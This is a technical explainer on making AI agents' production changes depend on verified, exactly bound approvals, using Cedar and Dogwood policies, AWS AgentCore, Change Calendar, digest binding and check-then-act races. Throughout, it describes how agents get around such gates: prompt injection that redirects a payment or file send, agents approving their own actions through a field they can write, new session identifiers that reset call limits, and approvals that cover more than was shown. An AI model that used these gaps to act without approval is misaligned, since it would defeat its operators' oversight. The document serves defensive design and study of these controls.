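AgentCore's gateway uses Cedar, which, unlike OPA, can't fetch facts or store copies of them. A Cedar request contains a principal (who is asking), an action, a resource and a context (a record of any other facts). According to Cedar's documentation, the application supplies these along with data about the people and things involved. Cedar evaluates its policies using only that information.

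Cedar cannot even read the current time. When its designers added dates and times, they left out a function for the current time because its result would vary between calls and their mathematical tools for analysing policies could not model it. The application passes the time in instead, according to Cedar's *datetime extension* (2024). As a result, the same request and data always produce the same decision under the same policies. An auditor who has the logged request for CHG-1042 can run it again a year later. With an OPA policy that queries the ticketing tool, the auditor would also need a log of what the tool returned that night.

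The drawback is that the calling application has more power over the outcome. It might calculate a single value such as "change_ok: true" and pass only that to Cedar. The *datetime extension* proposal criticises this practice because it moves the logic out of the policies and into application code, where it is harder to audit. For CHG-1042, the gateway should pass the status and the window's start and end times, and the policy should do the comparisons.

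### Interceptors and session history in AgentCore

In AgentCore, an interceptor can fetch data for Cedar, which cannot fetch data itself. In the sample in HKU SPACE's republished article, an insurer wants to keep users in the EU from reading individual claims. The interceptor identifies the user from a signed token, looks up their region, and adds it to the tool call's arguments as "geography". Cedar then evaluates a rule that forbids the call if the region is "EU". AWS says Cedar's evaluation takes under a millisecond, but the interceptor's start-up and lookup take additional time.

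This design places a trusted fact among arguments that the model wrote. The sample does this safely because its interceptor overwrites the field every time. If an interceptor wrote the field only after a successful lookup, a value from the agent would get through whenever the lookup failed. An interceptor for CHG-1042 should therefore remove any status the agent supplied before contacting the ticketing tool. If the tool does not respond, the interceptor can refuse the call itself, because the gateway returns an interceptor's reply immediately, according to AWS's *Types of interceptors*.

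AWS's *Temporal policies* describes AgentCore rules that depend on earlier events in a session, which is a series of calls that share an identifier. For each action, the gateway records a request, a response if the tool returned successfully, and an error if a policy denied the call or the tool failed. A rule can use events from the past 24 hours at most. AWS created a language for these rules, Dogwood, which extends Cedar. According to InfoQ's *AWS Open-Sources Dogwood, Extending Cedar to Govern Sequences of Agent Tool Calls* (2026), Dogwood's interpreter turns each condition about the past into a context field and fills it from the event history before Cedar evaluates the request. Policies with such conditions can't be analyzed automatically the way plain Cedar policies can.

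The session history can include a lookup of an approval in a ticketing tool, though not the approval itself. If the agent has a tool named "get_change" that reads tickets through the gateway, a temporal policy could permit the migration only if "get_change" returned "approved" for CHG-1042 in the last minute. The agent would start the lookup, but the gateway would record the ticketing tool's reply, so the agent could not alter it. AWS's *Authoring temporal policies* uses the same technique to restrict money transfers to accounts that an earlier lookup returned.

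Small differences in these rules matter a great deal:

- **An earlier reply can outlive a later one.** The operator "formerly within" asks whether a matching event occurred at any point in the period. If one lookup returned "approved" and another, thirty seconds later, returned "withdrawn", the condition would still hold. The operator "since" can also require that no withdrawal has appeared after the approval.
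- **A completed call is different from a good result.** One of AWS's examples is meant to ensure that tests pass before a deployment, but the rule only requires an earlier call to the test tool. A test tool can run successfully and report ten failures, so the rule should examine its output.
- **An approval can come from the wrong field.** A sample in AWS's *Securing AI agents with temporal policies in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* (2026) finds the word "approved" in the input of an approval call, which the caller writes. If the agent could call that tool, it could approve its own trade. The example in *Temporal policies* uses the tool's output instead.

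The application that calls the gateway chooses the session identifier, and a new identifier starts an empty history. This resets the count for any limit on the number of calls, so AWS warns against relying on such a limit to stop a determined caller. A rule that requires an earlier approval is harder to evade this way, because it denies the call when the history is empty. Adding or updating a temporal policy also ends the sessions in progress, so the agent has to repeat its lookups.

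### AWS Change Calendar

Change Calendar, part of AWS's Systems Manager, stores the periods in which a company allows or blocks changes. According to AWS, each calendar is either DEFAULT_OPEN, which allows actions except during its events, or DEFAULT_CLOSED, which blocks actions except during its events. The first type suits freezes and the second suits maintenance windows. If somebody forgets to enter a freeze, a DEFAULT_OPEN calendar still allows changes during it, whereas forgetting a maintenance window on a DEFAULT_CLOSED calendar at worst delays a change.

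Software reads a calendar through an operation described in AWS's *GetCalendarState*. The caller names one or more calendars and receives OPEN or CLOSED. If it names several, the answer is OPEN only when all of them are open. The company in the example could keep a DEFAULT_CLOSED calendar of windows for orders-db and a DEFAULT_OPEN calendar of company-wide freezes, and ask about both at once:

| Time and circumstances | Window calendar | Freeze calendar | Combined answer |
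|---|---|---|---|
| Friday 15:00 | CLOSED | OPEN | CLOSED |
| Saturday 22:10 | OPEN | OPEN | OPEN |
| Saturday 22:10, during a freeze | OPEN | CLOSED | CLOSED |
| Saturday 22:10, during a freeze that nobody entered | OPEN | OPEN | OPEN |

A caller can also query the state at another time, and the operation then returns when the state will next change. This helps with planning, but the gateway must query the current state, not the state at a time supplied by the agent. The operation returns an error if the named calendar does not exist, but it cannot detect when a caller names another team's calendar by mistake.

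AWS limits the operation to ten requests a second. Two hundred agents that each make a tool call every ten seconds would produce twenty requests a second. One program could instead read the state every ten seconds and share it with all of them, so the answer would be at most about ten seconds old. Storing the answer until the next scheduled change of state would be riskier, because somebody may declare a freeze in the meantime. The state can also be out of date when a company imports events from Google Calendar or Outlook, because the import uses an exported file, which will not contain events that people add later.

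The runbook check is a step of the type "aws:assertAwsResourceProperty". It calls GetCalendarState and passes only if the "State" field in the reply is OPEN. AWS has also published a version for stopping servers, in which a failed check sends an approval request to an administrator instead of ending the run. If the administrator approves, the runbook stops the servers even if the calendar is closed. Any failure of the step, including an error in the query, leads to the same request. The message cites a "critical business event" in every case, so the administrator would not know from it that the query had failed.

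Change Calendar covers only the timing of a change. It has no field for whether the database team lead approved migration 0187. AWS has a separate approval tool, Change Manager, but closed it to new customers on 7 November 2025, so a company starting now would have to combine the calendar with another ticketing tool.

### A policy for CHG-1042

The following policy assumes that the gateway prepares the context. It puts the agent's arguments under "call" and the results of its own lookups under "facts", so that the agent cannot write to the second group. The time comes from the gateway's clock. (AgentCore supplies the time itself, in a field that AWS's *Policy authoring guide* gives as "context.system.now".) In Cedar, the rule could look like this:

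```
permit (
  principal == Agent::"orders-migrator",
  action == Action::"apply_migration",
  resource == Database::"orders-db"
)
when {
  context.facts.status == "approved" &&
  context.facts.implementer == principal &&
  context.facts.target == resource &&
  context.facts.migration == context.call.migration &&
  context.facts.windowStart <= context.now &&
  context.now < context.facts.windowEnd &&
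  context.facts.calendar == "OPEN"
};
```

The identifier CHG-1042 does not appear, because the gateway uses it only to find the record. The same rule will serve the next migration of orders-db. Three calls would produce these results:

| | Saturday 22:10 | Friday 15:00 | Saturday 22:10, status missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status | "approved" | "approved" | Absent |
| Implementer, target and migration | Match | Match | Match |
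| Time within the window | Yes | No | Yes |
| Calendar | "OPEN" | "CLOSED" | "OPEN" |
| Result of the rule | True | False | Error |
| Decision | Allow | Deny | Deny |

On Saturday at 22:10, every comparison is true, so the rule permits the call. No other rule forbids it, and Cedar returns Allow.

On Friday, the first four comparisons succeed, but the fifth fails because the call comes at 15:00, before the window starts. Cedar stops there because one false comparison means the rule doesn't apply. No rule permits the call, so Cedar denies it.

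In the last case, the ticketing team has renamed the field "status" to "state", so the gateway finds nothing to copy. Cedar cannot compare an absent field with "approved", so the rule produces an error. Cedar skips rules that produce errors, and no other rule permits the call, so it returns Deny. The response also identifies the rule that failed, which lets the gateway report a broken lookup instead of a refused change. Tests can miss this kind of fault. If the calendar field were missing instead, Friday's call would still get an ordinary denial because Cedar would stop before reaching that field, and the error would first appear on Saturday night.

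### Why a missing fact must not count as true

A fact can go missing because a field was renamed, a credential expired or the network failed, and none of these is evidence that anyone approved the migration. If the decision point allowed the action when a fact was missing, anyone who could interrupt the connection to the ticketing tool could give the agent access to orders-db.

The policy above denies the call because it permits changes only when certain facts are present. It is just as natural to permit changes in general and forbid them during a freeze. Suppose the company took the calendar line out of the policy and added this rule:

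```
forbid (principal, action, resource == Database::"orders-db")
when { context.facts.calendar == "CLOSED" };
```

If the calendar field is missing, this rule produces an error too, and Cedar skips it. The other rule still permits the migration, so the agent can go ahead during a freeze. One Cloud Please's *Cedar* (2023) describes the same problem in a rule that forbids connections to an administrative endpoint unless the field "viaAdminNetwork" is true. For calls from other networks, the application left the field out instead of setting it to "false" as the rule's author expected, so Cedar allowed those calls.

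Cedar's designers considered denying every request when any policy produces an error, but decided against it because adding one faulty policy to an application with 100 working ones could make it suddenly refuse everything. That is a reasonable worry for a photo-sharing service with millions of users. For a gateway in front of a production database, the possible data loss from an unexpected permission is worse than the delay an unexpected refusal usually causes. Cedar's reply lists the errors, so the gateway can choose to turn an Allow with errors into a refusal.

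Policy authors can also use Cedar's keyword "has" to test whether a field exists, but the effect of a missing field depends on where they put the test. One Cloud Please puts it in an exception, forbidding the call unless the field exists and is true, so a missing field leads to a denial. The insurer's sample in HKU SPACE's article puts it in the condition, forbidding the call when the field exists and equals "EU". The call then stays permitted if the region is missing or is "UNKNOWN", the value the interceptor writes for any user it cannot find. A schema, which declares the fields each action needs, helps catch unsafe references before anyone deploys the policy.

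Rego has a similar problem, because its keyword "not" succeeds when a value is undefined, as Open Policy Agent's *Rego Keyword Examples* shows. A condition such as "not frozen" therefore holds both when the calendar is open and when nobody has loaded the calendar data. Rego policies commonly default to false when no rule applies, which Styra's *Rego Keyword* recommends for access control. That default doesn't help here, because the rule still applies when the data is missing. It is safer to require the calendar's state to equal "OPEN", because a missing value cannot meet that condition.

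A refusal because evidence is missing calls for a different response from a refusal because the evidence is unacceptable. In *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects*, CommitGate distinguishes an abort for missing evidence from an abort for evidence that is complete but stale, mismatched or otherwise unacceptable. For example, somebody should repair the lookup if CHG-1042 has no status, but the agent should stop if the status is "withdrawn". The distinction also matters to auditors. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (2026) classes the claim that an agent followed a policy as undecidable if the records lack a field that the policy needs. The gateway should therefore log the facts behind each decision, any facts that were missing, and the version of the policy that it applied.

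## Matching a change record to the exact action

The gateway can fetch a current, authentic copy of CHG-1042 and still let the wrong change through if the decision point compares too little of it with the agent's call. Each question below catches a call that would pass all the questions above it:

| Question | A call that only this question catches |
|---|---|
| Does the record exist? | The agent cites CHG-9999, which nobody ever filed |
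| Is it approved, and not on hold? | The approver has paused CHG-1042 while a colleague looks into a problem |
| Is the window open? | The agent starts on Friday afternoon |
| Does it name this target? | The agent cites CHG-1042 while changing the payments database |
| Does it name this operation? | The agent deletes the table "orders" |
| Does it name these arguments? | The agent submits a file called 0187 that contains an extra line |
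| Does it name this actor? | Another team's agent finds the number in the ticket and runs the migration itself |

If the ticketing tool stores holds in a separate field, that field needs a separate check, because a request can be approved and on hold at once. The first three questions can be answered from the record and the current time alone. The other four, which many products omit, require the details of the call.

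### Ticket numbers that nobody checks

Microsoft Entra Privileged Identity Management (PIM) gives people powerful roles only for limited periods. An eligible person activates a role, and the activation expires after a time that an administrator sets, up to 24 hours. The administrator can also require a ticket number, but PIM doesn't use it to check the ticket's state. Microsoft's *Configure Azure resource role settings in Privileged Identity Management* calls the number "an information-only field" and says that PIM doesn't enforce any correlation with a ticketing system. Microsoft's documentation for Entra directory roles uses the same wording.

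Microsoft's *ticketInfo resource type* shows that, for a ticket, PIM stores only the number and the name of the ticketing system, both as text. Someone can meet the requirement by typing CHG-9999, or by typing CHG-1042 a week after its window closed. The number may help an auditor later, but it doesn't restrict what anyone can do.

Microsoft published a guide to adding the missing lookup in the week of 8 June 2026, according to *Preview PIM role-activation extensions and dynamic-membership incident samples* (2026). The preview feature lets PIM call a service that the customer runs. As Microsoft's *Configure custom extensions for Privileged Identity Management role activation (Preview)* describes, PIM sends the service the person's identity, the role, its scope, the schedule and the ticket number. The service can look up the ticket and return a decision to approve or deny the activation. If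 it runs after the human approver, it can also defer its answer, for example until a change advisory board has met. Customers need a more expensive licence than the one that includes PIM itself. In an optional audit mode, PIM records denials and failed calls but doesn't enforce them, so the ticket number remains information-only while that mode is on.

Even with the lookup enforced, PIM sends its request before the person uses the role, so the request doesn't include the command that comes later. Until the role expires, whoever activates a database administrator's role under CHG-1042, or an agent working in that person's session, could apply migration 0187 or delete the table "orders". The lookup can confirm the record, the schedule, the person and roughly the target, but the gateway still has to match the operation and its arguments to the record.

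### Approving a tool and approving a call

The same gap appears in agent products, which often ask a person for approval before a tool runs. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) surveyed these mechanisms and found that several, including ChatGPT Actions and an approval function in the agent framework LangChain, attach an approval to the tool in general rather than to the literal command.

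An attacker can exploit a check on the tool's name without changing the tool. In an example from *ToolFence* (Li, Cao and Xiao, 2026), a user asks an agent to pay a bill, and text planted by an attacker leads the agent to pay the same amount to a different account. The check would pass because the agent still calls the expected payment tool. Likewise, on orders-db, "apply_migration" is the same tool whether the migration adds a column or deletes a table.

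European payment rules addressed this problem before AI agents existed. The code that approves a remote payment must be linked to the amount and the payee, the payer must see both, and changing either makes the code invalid. Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill (2026) applied this principle to agents in *Approve What, Exactly?* and audited ten agent runtimes against it. They could measure the link between approval and action in eight of the runtimes. In four of those eight, the action could still change after the user had approved it.

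Frameworks also differ in how they pair an approval with a call. Santos-Grueiro's *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* reports that LangChain's approval component matches approvals to waiting calls by their position in a list, while the coding framework OpenHands runs every waiting action once the user confirms. OpenAI's Agents SDK looks up each decision by the call's identifier and a fingerprint of its arguments, which makes it the only one of the three that would detect a changed argument.

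### Binding by digest

Binding makes an approval valid only for one exact operation, target and set of arguments. For a file such as a database migration, this is usually done with a hash function such as SHA-256, which turns a file of any size into a short string called a digest. The same file always gives the same digest, and changing a single character gives a different one. Nobody has publicly shown a practical way to make two different files with the same SHA-256 digest.

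For CHG-1042, the binding could work like this:

1. An engineer attaches migration 0187 to the change request. The ticketing tool computes the file's digest, say 9c41...e7.
2. The database team lead reads the file and approves it. The tool stores the digest as part of the approval.
3. On Saturday night, the agent calls "apply_migration" and submits a file.
4. The gateway computes the digest of the file it received and compares it with the one in the approval.
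5. If the digests match, the gateway runs that copy of the file. If they don't, it denies the call.

The gateway must compute the digest itself, because an agent could submit the approved digest with a different file. It must also run the copy it hashed, since someone could replace the file before the gateway fetched it again by name. Kodathala and colleagues remove the need for a second submission. Their gateway stores the call when it requests approval and afterwards executes only the stored call.

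A digest of the file leaves out everything else about the action. The same migration would pass on a different database. To cover the whole action, the ticketing tool can hash a short description of it:

```
{
  "action":      "apply_migration",
  "actor":       "orders-migrator",
  "file_sha256": "9c41...e7",
  "target":      "orders-db, production"
}
```

The ticketing tool and the gateway must produce this description in the same form. If one puts "target" first or adds a space, the digests will differ although the action is the same. In KedgeFlow, He and Yu avoid this with a restricted version of RFC 8785, a standard that fixes the field order and formatting of JSON data. Their version also rejects a description in which a field appears twice, which prevents one program from reading the first value and another from reading the second.

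He and Yu bind two more facts that are easy to miss. One is the target's "incarnation", which distinguishes a resource from a later one with the same name. If somebody deleted orders-db on Thursday and created a new database with that name on Friday, the name would still match but the incarnation would not. The other is a digest of the tool's definition, so that the meaning of "apply_migration" can't change after the approval. The agent's explanation of its request isn't part of the comparison, so rewording it can't widen the permission.

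A matching digest establishes that the gateway is running the approved file, but not that the approver understood the file or even saw it. Kodathala and colleagues tested how much it matters what the approver is shown, using 15 language models as automated approvers. The models caught 30% of attacks when they read a description written by the agent, and 98% when they read a card that the gateway had generated from the exact call. With the card, they also refused 16% of harmless requests that resembled attacks, though mostly because of a placeholder left in the test material. No people took part, so the study didn't measure how often a busy team lead would notice a bad migration. The results are still a good reason to show the approver the file itself rather than the agent's summary.

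An approval record can hold more than the digest of the file. Bindschaedler, Kossmann and colleagues (2026), in *Guarded Commits*, point out that a log entry reading "Alice approved" doesn't identify what Alice approved. Their design stores the digest of the item, a snapshot of the evidence the reviewer saw, and the version of the company's policy at the time. If the reviewer edits the item before approving it, the record holds digests of the original, the edit and the result, and only the result may go ahead. They tested the design by replaying 271,035 recorded cases of code review, translation and writing assistance, but didn't compare it with an approval system in use.

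### From free-text plans to fields

Engineers usually write change plans for each other. A plan might read, "Apply the delivery-date migration to the orders database, check the app, and restart the replicas if needed." A colleague would understand this, but a gateway can't check a call against "if needed". The ticket also may not identify the target in a form that software can read. BMC's *Information displayed on a ticket* describes work orders that don't have to link the affected service to an entry in the company's inventory.

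Asking a language model whether each call fits the plan would put the decision back inside a model. ToolFence, by Li and colleagues, instead uses a separate model to interpret the user's request before the agent starts. That model reads the request and the tool definitions, but no outside content, and translates the request into precise permissions that name the allowed tools and effects. Ordinary code then checks each call against these permissions. In AgentDojo tests with Qwen3-max, successful attacks fell from 21.2% to 0%, and the share of tasks completed when there was no attack fell by 2.0 percentage points.

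A change request should be translated into precise fields before approval, so that the team lead approves those fields rather than a plan that a model will interpret later. ToolFence also lets a reviewing model add a permission when the first translation missed a necessary step. On orders-db, the team lead should make that decision, because otherwise the model would widen a scope that a person had approved.

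Names raise the same issue of timing. *Agent-First Tool APIs* (Pan and Hou, 2026) describes a business system with 85 tools that accept descriptions such as "downtown branch" and find the exact record. If two branches match, the tool prompts the agent to choose. It can then preview the change, and if the change needs approval, the system saves a snapshot of the parameters with the approval request. Finding the exact record before approval makes sense for CHG-1042 too. If software resolved "the orders database" only after approval, the team lead would not know whether the approved change would affect the production database or a test copy. But these tools choose a record automatically when its match score is high enough. For a production change, the approver should always see the exact identifier.

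Templates for standard changes narrow the gap further. Somebody writes the operation once and leaves a few blanks, each with a limit. A template for adding an optional column might look like this:

| Field | What the template allows |
|---|---|
| Operation | Add one column that may stay empty |
| Target | orders-db or customers-db |
| Table | Any existing table except "payments" |
| Column name | Lower-case letters and underscores, and not already in use |
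| Type | Date, whole number or short text |
| Frequency | Five times a week |
| Expiry | Six months after the organisation approved the template |

The gateway can build the database command from these values, so the agent never writes one. Migration 0187 would fit this template, although the company in the example chose to file it as a normal change. A migration that also copied old delivery dates into the new column would not fit and would need its own approval.

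Kodathala and colleagues set out a similar rule for permissions that cover several actions. Every argument must equal the value the user approved, except those the permission explicitly leaves open within a limit. The permission also has a maximum number of uses and an expiry. A template that follows this rule can be narrow enough to use without a person reading each request, unless it includes a blank for "additional commands", which reintroduces free text.

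### One complete justification

A state check may rest on several facts from different systems, and each can be true without the whole amounting to permission. Santos-Grueiro proposes a condition, called commit-time authorization, that specifies how the facts must fit together. At the commit, the moment when the target makes a change durable, at least one complete and current justification must authorize the exact change. (Making the check and the change a single step is a separate problem.)

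In symbols, *c* is the exact change that the agent has asked for: its identifier, target, operation and digest. The letter σ stands for the state of the official records at that moment, and *x* = (σ, *c*) combines the two. A justification *J* has five parts: a grant *g*, premises *P*, dependencies *O*, a binding *b* and a path *e*. The company's policy Π determines which of them a given kind of change requires. Then:

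```
Valid(x, J)  ≡  Shape(J) ∧ Trusted(J) ∧ Coherent(J)
                ∧ Live(g, c) ∧ Current(P) ∧ Ready(O)
                ∧ Bound(b, c) ∧ Eligible(e)

Authorized(x, 𝒞)  ≡  ∃ J ∈ 𝒞 . Valid(x, J)
```

The symbol ∧ means "and". The second line means that at least one justification *J* in the set 𝒞 of those available is valid. The five parts apply to CHG-1042 as follows:

| Condition | Meaning | For CHG-1042 |
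|---|---|---|
| Live(*g*, *c*) | An approval is in force and names the whole change | The database team lead's approval of this file on orders-db |
| Current(*P*) | The facts that the approval relied on still hold | The table "orders" has the structure that the lead reviewed, and the window is open |
| Ready(*O*) | Earlier steps are complete | The backup before the migration has finished |
| Bound(*b*, *c*) | The request equals the approved change | The digests match |
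| Eligible(*e*) | The route to the change is still allowed | Nobody has cancelled the agent's run |

The other three conditions concern the evidence as a set. "Shape" requires each necessary part to appear exactly once, "Trusted" requires each part to come from a source trusted for it, and "Coherent" requires every part to name the same justification *J*. A policy must require a grant and a binding, but it need not require premises, dependencies or a path.

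An action needs only one valid justification, so a stale one doesn't block it if another is still valid. Suppose the policy accepts approval from either the team lead or a deputy, and both have approved CHG-1042. If the deputy withdraws approval, the lead's approval still covers the migration.

### Pooled evidence

"Coherent" looks like a formality, but without it a check can accept a change that nobody has approved. Santos-Grueiro gives an example with a ticket that an agent wants to edit. Somebody gives approval 3 when the ticket is at version 7. The ticket then moves to version 8, and somebody gives approval 4 for that version but later revokes it. Nobody revokes approval 3. The evidence now looks like this:

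| Evidence | Is the approval live? | Is its version current? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval 3 | Yes | No, version 7 | Invalid |
| Approval 4 | No, revoked | Yes, version 8 | Invalid |
| The grant from 3 with the version from 4 | Yes | Yes | Passes if the check takes each fact separately |

If a decision point checks separately for a live approval and for evidence for the current version, both checks pass on genuine records, even though no live approval covers version 8. The mistake is to let different justifications meet different conditions. Commit-time authorization requires a single justification that meets all of them.

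The Cedar policy for CHG-1042 has a similar weakness within a single ticket. It checks that the ticket's status is "approved" and that its migration field matches the agent's call. If an engineer attaches a revised migration after the approval and the ticketing tool doesn't reset the status, a call to run the revised migration passes both checks, even though only the old one was approved. The policy should instead compare the call with the digest stored in the approval.

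Santos-Grueiro proved in Lean, a language in which a computer checks proofs, that the full condition excludes this mistake. If the sources are honest, the identifiers are unique and the policy requires a premise, every accepted justification contains a live approval given at the current version. In a test with LangChain, the check refused a pooled request but allowed it once the coherence condition was removed. These cases were constructed, and none of the product flaws that Santos-Grueiro collected involved pooling, so it is unclear how often pooling happens in practice.

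When grants contained only an approval number, all three test services accepted a grant that belonged to a different change. Adding the whole change to the signed grant took 30 lines of code and stopped all six attempts to misuse a grant this way.

### Seventeen flaws in deployed products

To test whether binding fails outside the laboratory, Santos-Grueiro collected security advisories, which are vendors' notices describing a flaw and its fix. Santos-Grueiro set the selection rules before reading the advisories. Each had to be an official notice that named a corrected version, some form of permission (an approval, an entry on a list of allowed commands, or an operator's policy) and a lasting effect outside that permission. The rules excluded errors in parsing commands, forged approvals and actions that ran without approval. Santos-Grueiro also left out four advisories that were open to dispute.

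Seventeen remained, from OpenClaw, the coding tool Cursor and Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code. In twelve, the product did something the approval didn't cover, even though nothing had changed since the approval. For example, it ran an approved command with other arguments, in another directory or on another machine. In some of these, the approval screen had left out part of the command. In the other five, the approval still applied after something it depended on had changed, such as the contents of a script or the company's policy.

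Vendors classified four of the five as timing flaws, in which a fact changes after it is checked but before it is used. They classified none of the twelve that way. A gateway that looked up CHG-1042 immediately before the action ran would still have the problem behind the twelve if it compared too few fields.

The sample can't show how common such flaws are. Thirteen of the seventeen advisories concern OpenClaw, which may reflect how closely people have examined it. Santos-Grueiro also decided which condition each flaw violated, though a language model that independently classified twelve of the advisories agreed on eleven. The model also agreed on 18 of 21 decisions about which advisories to include. The advisories do show that widely used products have done more than was approved, and that vendors accepted these as flaws and fixed them.

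### Exact matches that add up to harm

Even perfect binding checks each action separately, so it can miss conflicts between approved actions. He and Yu describe a service that runs on three machines and needs two. Two agents each hold a valid approval to take a different machine out of service. Each request matches its approval exactly, but if both go ahead, only one machine is left. KedgeFlow doesn't yet prevent this, because the two approvals are separate and nothing reserves the capacity they share.

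A single agent's permitted steps can combine in the same way. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026), a user asks an agent to send an auditor only summary totals, but planted instructions lead it to ask to send report.csv. The request doesn't show what earlier steps put into the file. The proposed remedy is a trusted record of where each file's contents came from, so that the person approving can judge the consequence as well as the call. Binding by digest would help if somebody had approved that file in advance, but an agent often creates such a file minutes before sending it.

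### Binding to too much

The opposite mistake is to bind an approval to facts that don't matter. Suppose the gateway requires every field of CHG-1042 to be unchanged since the team lead approved it. If a colleague adds the comment "Good luck tonight" at 21:55 on Saturday, the ticket's version number goes up and the gateway refuses the migration.

In one of Santos-Grueiro's tests, a policy tied each approval to the version of a whole ticket. When somebody changed a field that the agent's task never used, the check refused four writes by one model and three by each of four others. Another test compared two ways of tracking changes on three services. The check refused all nine legitimate actions that followed an unrelated change when approvals depended on a counter for the whole service, but allowed all nine when approvals depended only on facts relevant to the action. Both versions refused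 all six actions that had lost their authority, so the narrower binding was no less safe in this small test.

An agent can also invalidate its own approvals. In another test, five models each sent two writes together, both approved at version 7 of a ticket. The first write moved the ticket to version 8, so the check refused the second every time. A team with two migrations for the same table would have the same problem. It could request approval for them as an ordered pair, with the second bound to the table structure that the first will produce.

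A useful test for each field is whether a change in it would alter the effect or could reasonably change the approver's mind. For CHG-1042, that gives roughly this list:

| Fact | Bind? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Contents of the migration file | Yes | They determine what happens to the database |
| Identity of orders-db, including its incarnation | Yes | The lead approved a change to this database |
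| Structure of the table "orders" | Yes | The lead reviewed the migration against it |
| The agent's account | Yes | The request names one implementer |
| Structure of other tables | Usually not | Migration 0187 doesn't touch them |
| Number of rows in "orders" | No | It changes with every sale |
| Comments on the ticket | No | They don't alter the change |
| The agent's explanation | No | The model can word it differently each time |

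Correcting a spelling mistake in a comment changes the file's digest, though the database will do exactly the same thing. The gateway could strip comments and spacing before hashing. Bindschaedler and colleagues do this in a limited way when they compare normalised versions of code changes to decide whether an earlier approval applies. They warn that loose normalisation can treat different cases as the same and apply an approval decision to the wrong one. In a migration, spacing inside quoted text is data, and some databases treat certain comments as instructions. For a file that changes a production database, it is safer to hash the exact bytes and ask the team lead to approve the file again after a spelling correction.

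## When approval changes between the check and the action

A match between CHG-1042 and the agent's call establishes that the approval covered the migration when the gateway read the record. The database changes a little later, and the approval may be gone by then:

| Time on Saturday (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 22:10:00.0 | The gateway reads CHG-1042, and the decision point returns allow |
| 22:10:00.5 | The database team lead spots a problem and withdraws the approval |
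| 22:10:01.0 | The gateway sends the migration to orders-db |
| 22:10:03.0 | orders-db commits the change |

Every component worked as designed, but orders-db changed without approval. This is a time-of-check to time-of-use problem, in which a program checks a fact, the fact changes, and the program acts on the old answer. In the classic case, a program confirms that a user may write to a file, and an attacker swaps the file before the program opens it.

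Agents can make the gap longer, because a model may spend time reasoning between reading a fact and acting on it. *Mind the Gap* (Lilienthal and Hong, 2025) is the first study of this problem in agents based on language models. Lilienthal and Hong examined by hand 66 AgentDojo tasks that need at least two tool calls. In 56 of them, a later call relied on something that an earlier call had read and that could have changed since. These 56 tasks have openings for an attack, but the count doesn't represent successful attacks.

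In tests with GPT-4o in a simulated Slack workspace, an average of 1.70 seconds passed between the check and the action. Merging each vulnerable pair of calls into a single tool cut this to 0.07 seconds. Rewriting users' prompts reduced the number of tasks with vulnerable plans from 55 to 53, and an automatic detector caught only 14% of the vulnerable sequences that the agent planned. With all three defences in place, the share of executed runs containing a vulnerability fell from 12% to 8%.

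A merged tool leaves less time for a change, but another program can still alter the record during those 0.07 seconds. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026) describes later work that found the same race in ten open-source browser agents, where a web page can change between the agent's plan and its click. On orders-db, the gateway does the checking, so the gap no longer includes the model's reasoning time. The remaining gap depends on how old the gateway's facts are and how long the change takes.

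### How many writes an old approval allows

Suppose the decision point uses a copy of the ticketing tool's records. A program makes a new copy every 60 seconds, and each copy takes 5 seconds to arrive. In the worst case, the lead withdraws the approval just after the program has read the record. The program reads it again 60 seconds later, and the decision point receives the news 5 seconds after that:

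```
longest exposure   =  time between copies + delivery delay
                   =  60 + 5  =  65 seconds

unapproved writes  =  exposure × writes per second
                   =  65 × 2  =  130 writes
```

Migration 0187 is a single change, so it can go wrong only once. The second calculation is for a job that might follow it, in which an agent fills in delivery dates for old orders at two writes a second. If withdrawals come at random moments, the exposure averages 35 seconds, or 70 writes. Other arrangements give other limits:

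| How the decision point gets the status | Longest exposure | Writes at two a second |
|---|---|---|
| Copy every 60 seconds, 5-second delay | 65 seconds | 130 |
| Copy every 10 seconds, 5-second delay | 15 seconds | 30 |
| Ticketing tool pushes each change, 5-second delay | 5 seconds | 10 |
| Fresh query for each write, half a second before the commit | 0.5 seconds | 1 |

For the copied and pushed records, the time between decision and commit must be added. Ten agents working at the same rate would make ten times as many writes. No setting reduces the number to zero, because the lead can always withdraw approval just after the last read. How much this matters depends on whether the writes can be undone. The team can blank out 130 delivery dates, but it may not be able to recall 130 refunds.

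### The stale check behind an AWS outage

Ordinary automation has the same weakness. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* confirms that in October 2025 a program relied on a check that had gone out of date. This contributed to an outage of DynamoDB, AWS's database service, in the Northern Virginia region. No AI agent or change request was involved.

The fault lay in the software that manages DynamoDB's entries in DNS, the system that translates names into network addresses. A program called the planner regularly writes a plan of which servers DynamoDB's names should lead to. Three copies of another program, the enactor, apply the plans. Before an enactor began, it checked once that its plan was newer than the last one applied. It then worked through the names one by one, and the following happened:

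1. One enactor passed its check, then fell far behind because it had to keep retrying its updates.
2. Another enactor applied a much newer plan to every name and started to delete old plans.
3. The delayed enactor, still relying on its original check, replaced the new plan with its old one at DynamoDB's main regional name.
4. The clean-up deleted that old plan, and with it every address for the name.

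The deletion also left the records in a state that the enactors could not repair, so engineers had to repair them. Customers had trouble connecting to DynamoDB from 23:48 Pacific time on 19 October until 02:40 the next morning, and other AWS services were affected into that afternoon.

The delayed enactor's update was a transaction, so it either took effect completely or not at all, but this didn't prevent it from applying an old plan. In a conference talk that Kazuya transcribed in *AWS re:Invent 2025*, AWS engineer Craig Howard explained that each update began by confirming that the enactor still held a lock. The lock showed that it was the enactor's turn, but not that its plan was still the newest. Comparing the plans' ages inside the same transaction would have stopped the old plan.

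Howard also said that the designers had expected enactors to install slightly old plans occasionally and had made this harmless, but had not imagined a plan this old. The 65-second limit for orders-db depends on a similar assumption, that copies keep arriving on schedule. If the copying program stalls, the decision point could go on using an hour-old approval. Each copy should therefore include the time the program read the record, and the decision point should deny the call if that time is more than, say, 65 seconds ago.

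### A change that outlasts its window

Permission can also expire while an action is running. Adding an empty column is often quick, but suppose orders-db has to rewrite the whole table, which takes 40 minutes. The agent calls "apply_migration" at 23:30 on Saturday. The window is open, so the policy allows the call, but the migration finishes at 00:10 on Sunday, ten minutes after the window closes.

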